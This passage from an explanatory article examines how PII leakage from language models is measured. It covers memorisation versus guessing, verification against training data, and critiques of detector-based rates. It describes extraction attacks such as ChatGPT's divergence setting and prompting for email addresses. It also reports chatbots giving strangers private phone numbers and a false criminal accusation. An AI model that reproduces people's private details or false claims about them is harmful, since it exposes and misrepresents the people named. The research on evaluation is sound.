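The highest figure is for ChatGPT in 2023. Nasr and colleagues studied it in a setting where it stopped answering like a chatbot and produced text resembling its training data. They searched 15,000 outputs with patterns for email addresses, postal addresses, phone numbers and fax numbers. They also used a language model to find items that patterns miss, such as names, birthdays and email addresses with "AT" in place of the @ sign. They then checked whether the strings appeared in their nine-terabyte dataset.

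Real PII, meaning PII that was in the dataset, appeared in 16.9% of all outputs and in 85.8% of the outputs with apparent PII. These figures imply a detected-entity rate of about 19.7%, so the rate would have been a fairly good guide here to how many outputs contained real details.

The table compares that result with the others.

| Source | Model and prompt | Items counted | Reference text | Verified share |
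|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* | 13-billion-parameter model, general request | Email addresses | Public web text | 0.29% |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-Neo-1.3B, sentence leading to an address | Distinct email addresses | Enron emails | 1.7% |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-J-6B, blank email header | Distinct email addresses | Enron emails | 7.5% |
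| *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* | Two fine-tuned models, half of a real passage | Distinct email addresses | Enron emails | 3–34% |
| Lukas and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, empty prompt | Distinct names | Court cases | 30% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Six fine-tuned models, empty prompt | Names, locations and race | Court cases | 39–61% |
| Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT in 2023, text resembling training data | Outputs with apparent PII | Nine terabytes of public text | 86% |

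The share of detected items that are real tends to be higher when the outputs resemble the training text. A model asked for a list of email addresses can make up plausible ones without reproducing any from its training data. But a model fine-tuned on court cases has seen a small set of similar texts several times, and it tends to write similar text that includes names from those cases.

Models can differ greatly under identical conditions, so resemblance isn't the whole explanation. The infilling study fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on the same 10,000 Enron messages. Such models fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given the first half of a passage, LLaDA-8B wrote email addresses that were real 33.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for Dream-7B, though both figures varied widely between training runs. Given the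 two ends of the passage instead, LLaDA-8B had a lower precision of 27.9% but recovered more of the real addresses, with recall rising from 2.0% to 6.3%.

The unit of counting also matters. In the earlier example of a company that fine-tunes a model on its correspondence, a detector marked 11 items in six of the ten outputs. Five of the 11 were Nora Whitfield's name or email address, both of which are on the company's private list. The other six were an invented phone number, a number that a user had typed, Marie Curie and three cities. The next table shows the verified share of the same ten outputs, checked first against the private list alone and then against the private list plus the public web.

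| Unit | Private list | Private list and public web |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 2/8 = 25% | 6/8 = 75% |
| All marks | 5/11 = 45% | 9/11 = 82% |
| Outputs with a mark | 3/6 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% |

Counting outputs gives the highest share because an output counts if even one of its marked strings is real. If an output contains three marked strings, each with an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 87.5%. ChatGPT's 85.8% is therefore consistent with a much lower share of real strings.

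Adding the public web raises the share in the example, but the extra matches are Lisbon, Warsaw, Paris and Marie Curie, which reveal no further private information. A larger reference text catches more real leaks, but it also contains more strings that a model could write by chance, especially short, common ones. Many of the names in the Enron emails are only first names, and a model could write "Sarah" without having read anyone's messages. Excluding names that the public model already produces, as Lukas and colleagues did, removes many of these matches. Email addresses and phone numbers are much less likely to match by chance, which is probably one reason their verified shares are lower.

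Nasr and colleagues set a minimum match length to rule out chance matches when they measured memorisation in general. They found that news articles written after the training collections shared no passages longer than 25 tokens with those collections, apart from direct quotations, so they counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens matched. A name or phone number is far shorter than that, so they could not rule out chance matches in the same way when they looked up PII. Some of the names they verified may be combinations that ChatGPT made up and that happen to occur somewhere in nine terabytes of text.

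### Why an unmatched item may still be real

A reference list can also miss real items. The list that Makhlouf and colleagues used covers only the Enron emails, and it leaves out any value they found in only one of the two versions of the emails, even if the models trained on that version. They describe their verified counts as a lower bound.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much even a very large reference text can miss. They split 494 ChatGPT outputs into 50-token passages and searched Google for each passage by hand. They found text from 150 of the outputs almost word for word on the web. An automatic comparison with their own dataset, which combined four of the largest public collections, found only 70, fewer than half as many. These were general passages rather than personal details, so the figures can't be used to correct the 85.8%.

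Nasr and colleagues estimated that with a random 200 gigabytes of their text they would have found slightly under 20% of the memorised passages they found with the full nine terabytes, and that doubling the full dataset might reveal another 20%. The source of the text also mattered. RefinedWeb, a one-terabyte collection of web pages, produced the fewest matches of the four datasets, fewer even than the Pile, which is less than half its size. Nasr and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training data resembles the Pile more closely. If two models with secret training data are compared this way, the one whose training data is closer to the reference text will appear to leak more.

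Differences in form can prevent a match even when the reference text is complete. Lukas and colleagues required exact matches, so "J. Doe" would not match "Mr. John Doe" even if both names referred to the same man. An email address written with "AT" and "DOT" will not match its usual form unless the evaluator converts it first.

Searching the training data cannot show whether an address the model guessed is real or a phone number it invented is in use. An evaluator could check by calling the number or writing to the address, but that would disturb the people the test is meant to protect.

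Conversely, a match doesn't always identify a living person. Training data contains sample addresses, characters from novels and phone numbers that now belong to someone else. The Enron messages are more than twenty years old, so many of the addresses in them have probably stopped working. The multilingual models often wrote general addresses beginning with "info@" or "service@", which may be real but don't identify anyone. A match also doesn't show whether the model memorised the string or assembled it from cues in the prompt.

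A narrow reference list misses some real items, so a low verified share is weak evidence of how many unmatched items are invented. In the rerun of the Zeng test, 27 email addresses were in the Enron list and 1,605 were unresolved. An evaluator can improve the estimate by searching more widely for a random sample of the unmatched strings. If a search for 200 of the 1,605 found six on the web, that would suggest that about 48 of the 1,605 are real, with a 95% interval from 22 to 103. The estimated share of real addresses would then rise from 1.7% to 4.6%, with an interval from 3.0% to 7.9%. Typing the strings into a public search engine would disclose them to another company, so a test on confidential data would need a private copy of the text to search.

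## Does a match with the training data show that the model memorised it?

A match shows that the model could have learned the item from its training data. Calling the match memorisation also assumes that the model would not have produced the item without training on it, which is often doubtful.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The email of Nora Whitfield is" and outputs nora.whitfield@gmail.com, which occurs once in its training data, on a tennis club's web page. A model trained without that page might well output the same address, because many people use their full name as their address and Gmail is a very common provider.

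Another prompt gives an office's contact details and ends with "Tel. +1 214 555 0134, Fax". The model correctly writes +1 214 555 0135. Offices often have consecutive phone and fax numbers, so adding one to the phone number is a good guess.

When prompted for a story, a third model names the heroine Sarah Johnson. That name appears in its training data, but it also appears in almost any large collection of text.

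The usual formal definition compares models trained with and without the item. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives it as

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

Here A is the training procedure, S is a random part of the training data that includes the item x, and S′ is a random part that does not. L measures how accurately the trained model reproduces x, and E is the average over many trained models. If L is the chance that the model writes x in reply to a fixed prompt, Nora Whitfield's address might score 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01, while a private mobile number might score 0.20 − 0.00 = 0.20. Estimating both averages requires training many models, so most researchers use tests that need less computation.

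### How much of the answer is in the prompt?

One cheaper test looks for cues, meaning text in the prompt that already reveals part of the target. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* scores the overlap between a target s and a prompt p as

c(s, p) = (length of the longest unbroken run of characters that s and p share) / (length of s)

The score ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, and for phone numbers it uses only the digits. For email addresses, the researchers score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", then average the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

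The prompt "name: Nora Whitfield, email:" contains all 13 letters before the @ sign in the address, and the word "email" contains four of the five letters of "gmail". The score is (13 × 1 + 5 × 0.8)/18, or about 0.94. The fax number scores 0.91 because 10 consecutive digits of its 11 also appear in the phone number. Sarah Johnson scores close to 0.

The researchers then compute a hit rate using only the items whose overlap is below a threshold τ:

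HR(τ) = share of items with c(s, p) < τ that the model reproduces exactly

They applied this measure to the three multilingual models described in the previous section, using contact details in 32 languages from mC4, the models' training data. Each prompt was the 100 tokens that came before the item in the training text, and the model always chose the most probable next token. The largest model gave these results:

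| | Reproduced | Hit rate | Average overlap, reproduced items | Average overlap, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The hit rate was close to zero in every language for items with an overlap below 0.5. The researchers inspected the hits by hand and found that many were fax numbers or extensions that differed by a digit or two from a number in the prompt. French accounted for 59 of the 118 phone numbers because the French pages contained many such near-duplicates.

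The hit rate did not quite reach zero. The results by language include an English phone number reproduced at an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one at 0.33, although the researchers write that models reproduced phone numbers only at high overlap. The largest model also reproduced a Belarusian email address with no overlap. These few items are the best candidates for memorisation in the test.

A second test prompted the models for a person's email address or phone number, given the person's name and sometimes one other contact detail. The largest model recovered 172 email addresses, a hit rate of 0.06%. Across the three models, about 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and most of them were closely based on the person's name. The few phone numbers recovered were all Russian, and each prompt included an email address containing the number's digits.

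### The same test on addresses the model never saw

The strongest evidence for guessing comes from another experiment in the same work. The researchers collected 16,826 items from text outside the training data and removed any email addresses that also appeared in the training data. At every overlap threshold, the models reproduced these unseen items about as often as the training items. The probabilities the models gave the correct strings also rose with overlap in nearly the same way for both groups. Training on an item therefore made little difference on average, although the models could have memorised a few of the thousands of items without changing the average much.

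The researchers also tried eight membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. The attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with unseen items, because such attacks often fail on language models even when memorisation is not in doubt.

The amount of overlap doesn't prove whether the model memorised or guessed. The model may have memorised Nora Whitfield's address even though the overlap is high enough that it could have guessed it, and a test restricted to low overlap leaves such cases undecided. A model can also guess details that have low overlap. Sarah Johnson's name has almost none, and a model that starts with a blank email header can write a name first and then derive the address from it.

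The score also misses some cues because it counts only the longest unbroken shared run. If the fax number had been +1 214 565 0134, with one digit changed in the middle, the prompt would reveal ten of its eleven digits, but the longest shared run would be five digits and the score would be only 0.45.

The models in this work are older and much smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers did not fine-tune them or use attacks designed specifically to extract PII, and they allowed one attempt per prompt when testing cues. Their results are good evidence that many reported matches are guesses, but weak evidence about how much a current model would reveal to a persistent attacker.

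### Evidence that models do memorise

Subramani and colleagues took the 483 items from the Pile that they had confirmed by hand and gave models up to 80 of the tokens before each one. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It reproduced 19.6% of email addresses and 14.2% of IP addresses, but only 3.3% of ordinary phone numbers and 4.9% of those with a country code. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of all items.

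An item counts as memorised if the model continues the training text with it exactly. An IP address therefore counts even if it already appeared a few lines earlier in the prompt, as it might in a server log. The 13.6% is a rate of exact completion, and it may include items the model copied from the prompt or guessed. The low rate for phone numbers is consistent with some guessing, since their digits are harder to guess than an email address built from a name, but random digits are probably also harder to memorise.

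Makhlouf and colleagues have better evidence, because they counted how often each Enron address and number occurs in the Pile. They pooled 63 runs across seven models and three kinds of prompt, and treated an address or number as recovered if any run produced it.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
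| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

A model that only applied the pattern first.last@enron.com should not output an address so much more often when it occurs 50 times than when it occurs once. Frequent addresses may be somewhat easier to guess, for instance because more of them follow the company's format, but that hardly explains a ratio of 160, and it explains the phone numbers even less.

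Some of the rare items may still be guesses. The recovery rate is nearly flat up to five occurrences, as it would be if the model were guessing. A company's numbers often share their first six digits. If the company uses 3,000 of the 10,000 possible endings, a model that knows those six digits and picks an ending at random will be right 30% of the time.

Long passages leave less room for guessing. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia-2.8B the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Enron texts and calculated the probability q that one attempt would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

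1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a passage with q = 16.2%, 14 attempts give a better than 90% chance that it appears. The researchers repeated the calculation on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that the model had not seen. With 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones.

The unseen emails came from a different source, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in how predictable the two collections are. The targets were also stretches of ordinary text, most of them much longer than an email address, so the comparison doesn't show that a short match is memorised. It does show that a single attempt misses many passages the model can reproduce. When the model always chose the most probable token, it reproduced only 1.3% of the training passages, while repeated sampling could reproduce up to 9.0%.

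### Fine-tuning, and what the model could do before it

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner comparison, because an evaluator can test the model before training it on the private data. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, on them. Each address occurred exactly once. They prompted the model before and after fine-tuning with the same 25,000 ten-token snippets of unrelated web text, which were unlikely to supply useful cues. The first run checked that the original model did not already produce the addresses.

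After the model had seen each address three times, once in each pass over the data, sampling recovered 283 addresses. A model trained on half as many addresses produced 57. A single occurrence in the fine-tuning data can therefore be enough for a model to produce an address. The model could still have guessed addresses, because fine-tuning on thousands of them also teaches it their usual formats and domains.

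Borkar and colleagues also found 177 addresses that a model produced only after later training on other text. When they removed later text containing the same names and repeated that stage of training, the model produced only 10 of the 177. They call this assisted memorisation, in which similar text makes an earlier item retrievable. The later text may instead have made certain names more probable, and the model then guessed the rest of each address. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to repeat the training without the 177 addresses but with the later text.

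Guesses can outnumber memorised items even on confidential records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from about 26,000 private discharge summaries at a German hospital. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it wrote that name next. They also counted how many distinct names in each model's output appeared anywhere in the records.

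| Model | Correct next name, before → after fine-tuning | Distinct names found anywhere in the records, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 719 → 1,334 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 1,002 → 310 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 671 → 770 |

The original models had no access to the records, yet they produced hundreds of names that match them. Many of these names are probably common in Germany, and a correct next name may have appeared earlier in the prompt. The rise for Llama 3.2 1B could be chance, since repeated fine-tuning runs averaged 1,081 distinct names with a standard deviation of 669. An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned model and treated all 1,334 matches as memorised would have greatly overstated what it had learned from the patients' records.

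Szep and colleagues found that the model gave higher probabilities to the correct names after fine-tuning. That could be memorisation, but a model trained on thousands of discharge summaries also learns where names usually appear in them.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the items. In a smaller test on the Enron emails in the cue study, GPT-J-6B completed 0.95% of the addresses from the preceding text. Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, completed 19.6% of the addresses in the test by Subramani and colleagues.

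Subramani and colleagues sampled marks rather than distinct values, so a value that occurs a thousand times can receive a thousand marks. Suppose 900 addresses occur once and one address occurs 100 times. The repeated address is about 0.1% of the addresses but 10% of the occurrences, so sampling occurrences will select it far more often than sampling distinct addresses would. If their sample contained many widely copied addresses, such as a programmer's address in a software licence, the repetition results suggest that a high rate of exact completion is unsurprising.

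Repetition alone may not be enough to make a model memorise a name. In the hospital records, how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The learning rate sets how strongly each example changes the model. The names appeared in the model's input documents but not in the answers it was trained to write, so training did less to reinforce them.

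The number of attempts also matters. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, which has the same lead author as the cue study, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a conventional 1.1-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails for one pass. They removed prompts containing other email addresses, but not those containing names. Of 3,000 addresses, 213 (7.1%) had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts, compared with only 5 of 3,000 phone numbers.

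An address meets that standard if a single attempt has about a 1 in 14,400 chance of producing it, and a guess based on the owner's name could easily do that well. A model that got the first six digits of a phone number right and generated the last four at random would also meet it, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Luo and colleagues compared training text with unseen spam, but they used ordinary passages and a different type of model, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 213 addresses were guesses.

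The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. The cue study found almost no memorisation of contact details scattered across web pages, while the clearest evidence for memorisation concerns long stretches of text or details that appeared dozens of times in the training data. An evaluator cannot tell from either result which explanation applies to a particular match.

### Controls that can settle the question

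**Held-out values** are real details of the same kind that were not in the training data. To assess a match like Nora Whitfield's address, an evaluator could prompt the model with the names of 1,000 people whose first.last@gmail.com addresses are in the training data and 1,000 whose addresses are not. If the model gives the right address for 5% of the first group and 4% of the second, only about a fifth of the matches in the first group depend on the addresses having been in the data. If it gives the right address for only 0.1% of the second group, nearly all the matches in the first group do. The groups must be similar in language, format and overlap with the prompt. For a commercial model with secret training data, addresses first published after its training ended could form the second group.

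This control gives a rate for a group but doesn't identify which matches are memorised. To test a single item, the evaluator needs a reference model that was not trained on that item. The original model before fine-tuning requires no extra training, but it hasn't learned the general style of the new documents either. *TRAP* (2026) uses a better reference, a second model trained in the same way on the other half of the data. Both models learn what discharge summaries look like, but only one has seen the particular item. A single pair of models still gives a noisy result, because chance affects both the split and the training.

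With many such models, an evaluator can estimate the value of the formula at the start of this section. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) applied this kind of comparison to texts in several languages and found small effects for most of them. The score was below 0.02 for over 95% of the Spanish texts. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter standard called contextual memorisation. It requires the model to predict the item better than it could by learning the language from all the other data, however long that learning took. A phrase that any competent model would eventually predict from context therefore doesn't count as memorised.

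**Planted values** largely rule out guessing as an explanation for a match. A developer inserts a random phone number into the training text and later checks whether the model produces it. If all ten digits are random, a correct first attempt is almost impossible without memorisation. The developer can also compare the probability the model assigns to the planted number with those it assigns to thousands of random numbers left out of the training text. This reveals partial memorisation before the model ever writes the full number.

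*Hubble* (2025) is a set of models built for research on memorisation, with biographies planted in their training data. The researchers give a model part of a biography, in some tests only the name, and check whether it can supply the rest. They describe the results as lower bounds because a better attack might retrieve more. The biographies have to be planted before training, and the tests measure how easily a model memorises that kind of item, so they can't show where an address in an existing output came from.

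### When a correct guess matters anyway

Makhlouf and colleagues are right, for some purposes, to count a correctly guessed address as a leak. If the question is whether a stranger can use the model to contact Nora Whitfield, or whether a filter should block the reply, the address only has to be correct and private to count. A correct guess also gives the recipient true information about a named person, unlike an invented phone number that happens to be in use.

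An email address in a model's output may expose little if it can be guessed from the person's name. Someone who already knows the name can try first.last@gmail.com without the model, and the model's output doesn't show whether that address is correct. The exposure is greater if the model also gives the name, or links the address to an illness or a criminal case.

Other questions do require proof of memorisation. If a model fine-tuned on hospital records writes a person's name, this reveals that the person was a patient only if the model learned the name from those records. Evidence of memorisation is also needed to judge whether differential privacy or removing duplicates has reduced what the model learned about individuals, because after either measure the model can still match the training data by guessing.

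Whether the model memorised or guessed an address also matters for deletion requests. Removing Nora Whitfield's address from the training data and retraining should stop the model from reproducing it from memory, but a model that guessed it may give the same answer again. Deletion can also expose other people. When Borkar and colleagues removed the addresses that a model had produced and fine-tuned it again, the new model produced different ones, and new addresses stopped appearing only after several rounds.

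Their count covers only addresses in the model's training data, so it would miss a deleted address that the new model still generated. A developer checking that a deletion worked should therefore keep the deleted address on the search list.

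## Why is the rate used as a stand-in for risk, and when is that justified?

Tracing a marked string to its origin takes training data, search tools or extra models that many evaluators don't have, so they often report the detected-entity rate instead and treat it as a sign of risk. Ma and Rajtmajer, who are unusually open about this, found a marked item in 0.5 to 1.2% of their synthetic texts and don't assume that every item is a real leak from the private data. They use the rate to show how likely a model is to write "sensitive-looking content which can still pose privacy risks in deployment". A working detector is nearly enough to support that claim. But they also conclude from the low rates that the privacy risks are minimal, which requires a further argument about harm.

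### How Ma and Rajtmajer measured leakage

Their method, called RPSG, turns private posts into synthetic ones that researchers could share. They tested it mainly on a collection of Reddit posts about poverty and financial hardship, with 8,948 posts in its training portion. Anyone could read these posts on Reddit, but the researchers treated them as private. RPSG processes each selected post as follows:

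1. Regular expressions replace strings that look like PII with masks.
2. A summarising model writes condensed versions of the post, and the program keeps five that match its meaning and mood.
3. The program picks one of the five. It can add random noise to this choice, as differential privacy requires, but the researchers turned the noise off for the leakage test.
4. A language model expands the chosen version into a realistic post and then rephrases it.
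5. Two filters drop the texts most similar to the original posts and those that a small model finds easiest to predict.
6. The regular expressions run again on the remaining texts.

The researchers then ran StarPII, the detector built for program code, on 1,000 synthetic texts and counted a text as leaked if StarPII marked at least one entity in it.

Measuring after the last filter is a reasonable way to judge whether the finished dataset is fit to publish, but a poor way to judge how well the rewriting protects people. If the language model had copied 50 email addresses from the original posts and the regular expressions in step 6 had removed them all, the rate would be the same as if the model had copied none. A second scan just before step 6 would show the difference.

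Regular expressions can find email and IP addresses but not most names, so names probably make up much of what StarPII still marked. StarPII marks even a first name on its own, such as "John" in Chinglin's help thread, so a synthetic post about an invented woman called Sarah could count as leaked.

### The earlier method that they cite

Ma and Rajtmajer say they follow the method of *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and use its evaluation pipeline and detection model. However, the leakage experiments in *DecodingTrust* work quite differently from theirs.

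One experiment used about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. The researchers left out addresses at Enron itself because their pattern makes them easy to predict. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a particular person's address and counted a leak only if the output contained the complete, correct address. GPT-3.5 produced up to 5.23% of the addresses and GPT-4 up to 3.97% when given the text that came before the address in the original email. GPT-4 reached 48.19% when the prompt instead gave five other people's addresses at the same domain. Both models stayed below 1% when the examples came from other domains, which suggests that much of the higher figure depends on seeing addresses at the same domain.

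In another experiment, the researchers put personal details into a conversation, most of them random strings, and asked the model to repeat them. They tested 18 types of information, with 100 runs per type in each setting, and again counted only correct answers.

Neither experiment needs an entity detector, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. If a model makes up an address for Nora Whitfield, the private person in the earlier examples, the *DecodingTrust* rule doesn't count it as a leak, but Ma and Rajtmajer's rule does if StarPII marks the address.

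Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that differences in method limit the comparison with *DecodingTrust*, but they still describe their rates as notably lower and take this as a sign of minimal risk. Their rule is the more inclusive one. Applied to the same outputs with a good detector, it would give a rate at least as high, because the detector should mark every correct address. Their lower rates therefore probably reflect the prompts and the redaction. The *DecodingTrust* prompts always ask for a named person's address, while Ma and Rajtmajer ask a model to rewrite a post from which a program has already removed such details.

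### Practical reasons for using the rate

There are good reasons to use the rate as a proxy for risk. Training data are often secret, searching a substitute dataset takes substantial resources, and checking whether a phone number is in use may mean calling a stranger.

For a company planning a filter to stop its chatbot from giving out phone numbers, the detected-entity rate on ordinary traffic is the right measure. The filter has to block or pass each reply almost instantly, before anyone can check whose number it contains, so it relies on the form of the string. If the detector marks 1.2% of a million daily replies, the filter will block 12,000 of them, whether or not the numbers are real.

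Ma and Rajtmajer faced fewer of these obstacles because they had the original posts, and RPSG links each synthetic text to the post it came from. A rate of 0.5 to 1.2% means 5 to 12 marked texts per thousand. Someone could have compared those texts with their source posts in an afternoon and reported how many marked items came from the posts. An item missing from the source post might still be a real detail from the language model's training data, but it would not be a leak from the private posts.

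### From sensitive-looking text to harm

To get from a low rate to a low risk, an evaluator has to assume that:

1. text that looks sensitive can do harm even if its details are invented or wrong;
2. the detector marks the kind of text that does harm;
3. a lower rate means less harm.

### Harm from wrong phone numbers

The best evidence that wrong details cause harm comes from people whose phone numbers chatbots have given to strangers. Eileen Guo's article in Monitor, originally for MIT Technology Review, describes what happened to Daniel Abraham, a 28-year-old software engineer in Israel. In March 2026 a stranger messaged him on WhatsApp for help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. Gemini had given Abraham's private number as Paybox's customer support number. He doesn't work for Paybox, and Paybox doesn't offer support on WhatsApp.

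When Abraham asked Gemini the same question, it gave another third party's number. Guo also tried, and got the number of a credit card company that works with Paybox. Abraham then searched for his own number and found that someone had posted it in 2015 on a local question-and-answer site. The post could explain where Gemini got the number, but it doesn't explain why Gemini connected it with Paybox.

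Pérez Colomé reported in November 2026 on a Spanish engineer who heard from people trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a restaurant, among others. When he could find out which system had given them his number, it was mostly Gemini Flash and in one case ChatGPT. Two companies' models are very unlikely to produce the same nine-digit number by separate random guesses. They may have drawn on the same web page, or the digits may form a pattern that models tend to produce. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) says that experts are investigating the source of the error.

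His case also shows harm to someone other than the number's holder. The wrong number led one woman to reveal health information to a stranger. She thought she was writing to a clinic and asked him about a treatment for menopause symptoms, in a message that showed her name and photo. No scan of the model's outputs would count that disclosure, because it happened in her message.

In other cases, the numbers were correct or had once been. Guo reports that in April a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a reporter getting their own real but outdated details. An outdated number may now belong to someone else, who could receive the reporter's calls. The Reddit user's story of a month of misdirected calls is weaker evidence, because the user didn't respond to Guo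 and she could not verify it.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's details from the internet, told Guo that customer queries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. Some were about plausible but wrong details about other people. The queries are not confirmed incidents, and DeleteMe sells a remedy for the problem.

No model is known to have invented the number in any of these cases. Abraham's was online, and the origin of the Spanish engineer's is unclear. But if a model invented a number that happened to be in use, strangers would call it for the same reason, so the assumption that wrong details can do harm seems sound for phone numbers.

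The harm depends on how the model presents the phone number and who reads it. Strangers contacted Abraham and the Spanish engineer because a chatbot said the number would reach a business. The same digits would probably never cause a call if they appeared in a synthetic Reddit post that a researcher used to train a classifier. The cases that best support Ma and Rajtmajer's reasoning also involve phone numbers, and StarPII has no class for those.

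### False statements about real people

European law can treat inaccurate information about a person as a violation in itself. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This is hard to apply to a language model, which has no entry for a person that someone could edit. The privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under the accuracy requirement, including one in Norway in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely stated that a man had murdered two of his children.

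A German court has also held Google responsible for its AI's answers. Google's AI Mode had shown users false claims that a professor of neuroradiology had sexually harassed his secretary, received a suspended prison sentence and left his hospital with a six-figure payment (Fabbretti, 2026, *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*). Another person had committed the offence. Fabbretti reported in October 2026 that this was the second German ruling to treat the output of Google's AI search as the company's own statement.

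These cases support the assumption that an output can do harm without revealing anything true, but they give less support to counting entities. The harm in the false story comes from what it claims about the professor, and a detector would mark his name the same way in an accurate summary of his career. An evaluator worried about such statements would do better to choose real people, ask the model about them and check its claims against reliable records.

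### A detector built for code

The second assumption, that the detector marks harmful text, is doubtful for StarPII on Reddit posts. *StarCoder* (Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the detector, reports F1 scores on annotated code of above 90% for names, email addresses and IP addresses, 73% for passwords, 59% for usernames and 57% for keys. Names in code often appear in predictable places, such as copyright lines or comments about who wrote a function, but they can appear anywhere in a Reddit post.

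BigCode, which developed StarPII, used it to prepare the training data described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). It redacted all six classes in source code and programmers' discussions, but only names, keys and emails in documentation and web pages about mathematics. StarPII's terms of use on Hugging Face permit using it only to find PII and remove it from datasets.

NVIDIA's *gliner PII* (2025) warns that the performance of the company's own detector varies with subject area, format and threshold, and recommends validation and human review where the stakes are high. Ma and Rajtmajer could have validated StarPII by labelling the names and other details in a few hundred of the original posts and counting how many it found. That would give a fair idea of how much PII it misses in this kind of text, provided the posts contained enough PII.

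False alarms also matter when rates are this low. At a specificity of 99.5%, they alone could account for the bottom of the range that Ma and Rajtmajer report.

### When a lower rate means less harm

Let r be the detected-entity rate, h₁ the average harm from a marked output and h₀ the average harm from an unmarked one. The average harm per output is

H = r × h₁ + (1 − r) × h₀

A fall in r means a proportional fall in H only if h₁ stays the same and h₀ is negligible. Suppose harm is the number of leaks. The detector marks 20 of 1,000 outputs from an old model, including two leaks, and misses a third leak. It marks 10 of 1,000 outputs from a new model, including four leaks, and misses three more. The rate has halved from 2% to 1%, but the number of leaks has risen from three to seven.

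A model can have a lower rate but a higher risk if it invents fewer details and memorises more. In counts by Makhlouf and colleagues, the model with the most email-like strings isn't always the one with the most real addresses. This is a reason to be careful with Ma and Rajtmajer's comparison of models. They report lower rates for advanced models such as GPT-4o-mini than for older ones such as GPT-2, and suggest that better language understanding and alignment explain the difference. But with 1,000 texts per model, even the widest gap in their range, 0.5% against 1.2%, could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the older models may simply put more invented names in their stories.

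The rate is much more useful for comparing one system before and after a change, using the same prompts, the same detector and the same kind of text. For example, a company might change its chatbot's system prompt and want to know whether the chatbot now gives out fewer contact details. The detector will probably make similar errors both times, and the share of marked items that are real is less likely to differ than it would be between two unrelated models.

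Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the company runs 1,000 prompts once before and once after the change.

| | Marked after | Not marked after |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked before** | 20 | 30 |
| **Not marked before** | 10 | 940 |

The rate falls from 5% to 3%. Only the 40 prompts whose result changed provide evidence of a difference. If b is the number marked only before and c the number marked only after, the standard error of the difference is

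√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 400/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.63 percentage points

The 95% interval for the fall is 0.8 to 3.2 points. Two separate sets of 1,000 prompts with the same rates would give a wider interval, from 0.3 to 3.7 points. Reading the 40 pairs of replies also shows what changed. If the chatbot has stopped giving the phone numbers of public libraries, the fall in the rate does not mean that privacy has improved.

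A sudden rise can be worth investigating even if nobody knows what share of the marked items is real. If a rate that has stayed near 1% for months jumps to 6% after an update, something has changed in the model, the users' questions or the detector. Reading a sample of the marked outputs will often show which. A low, stable rate is less informative, because a model that regularly leaks information in a form the detector misses could produce the same rate.

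### Optimising against the detector

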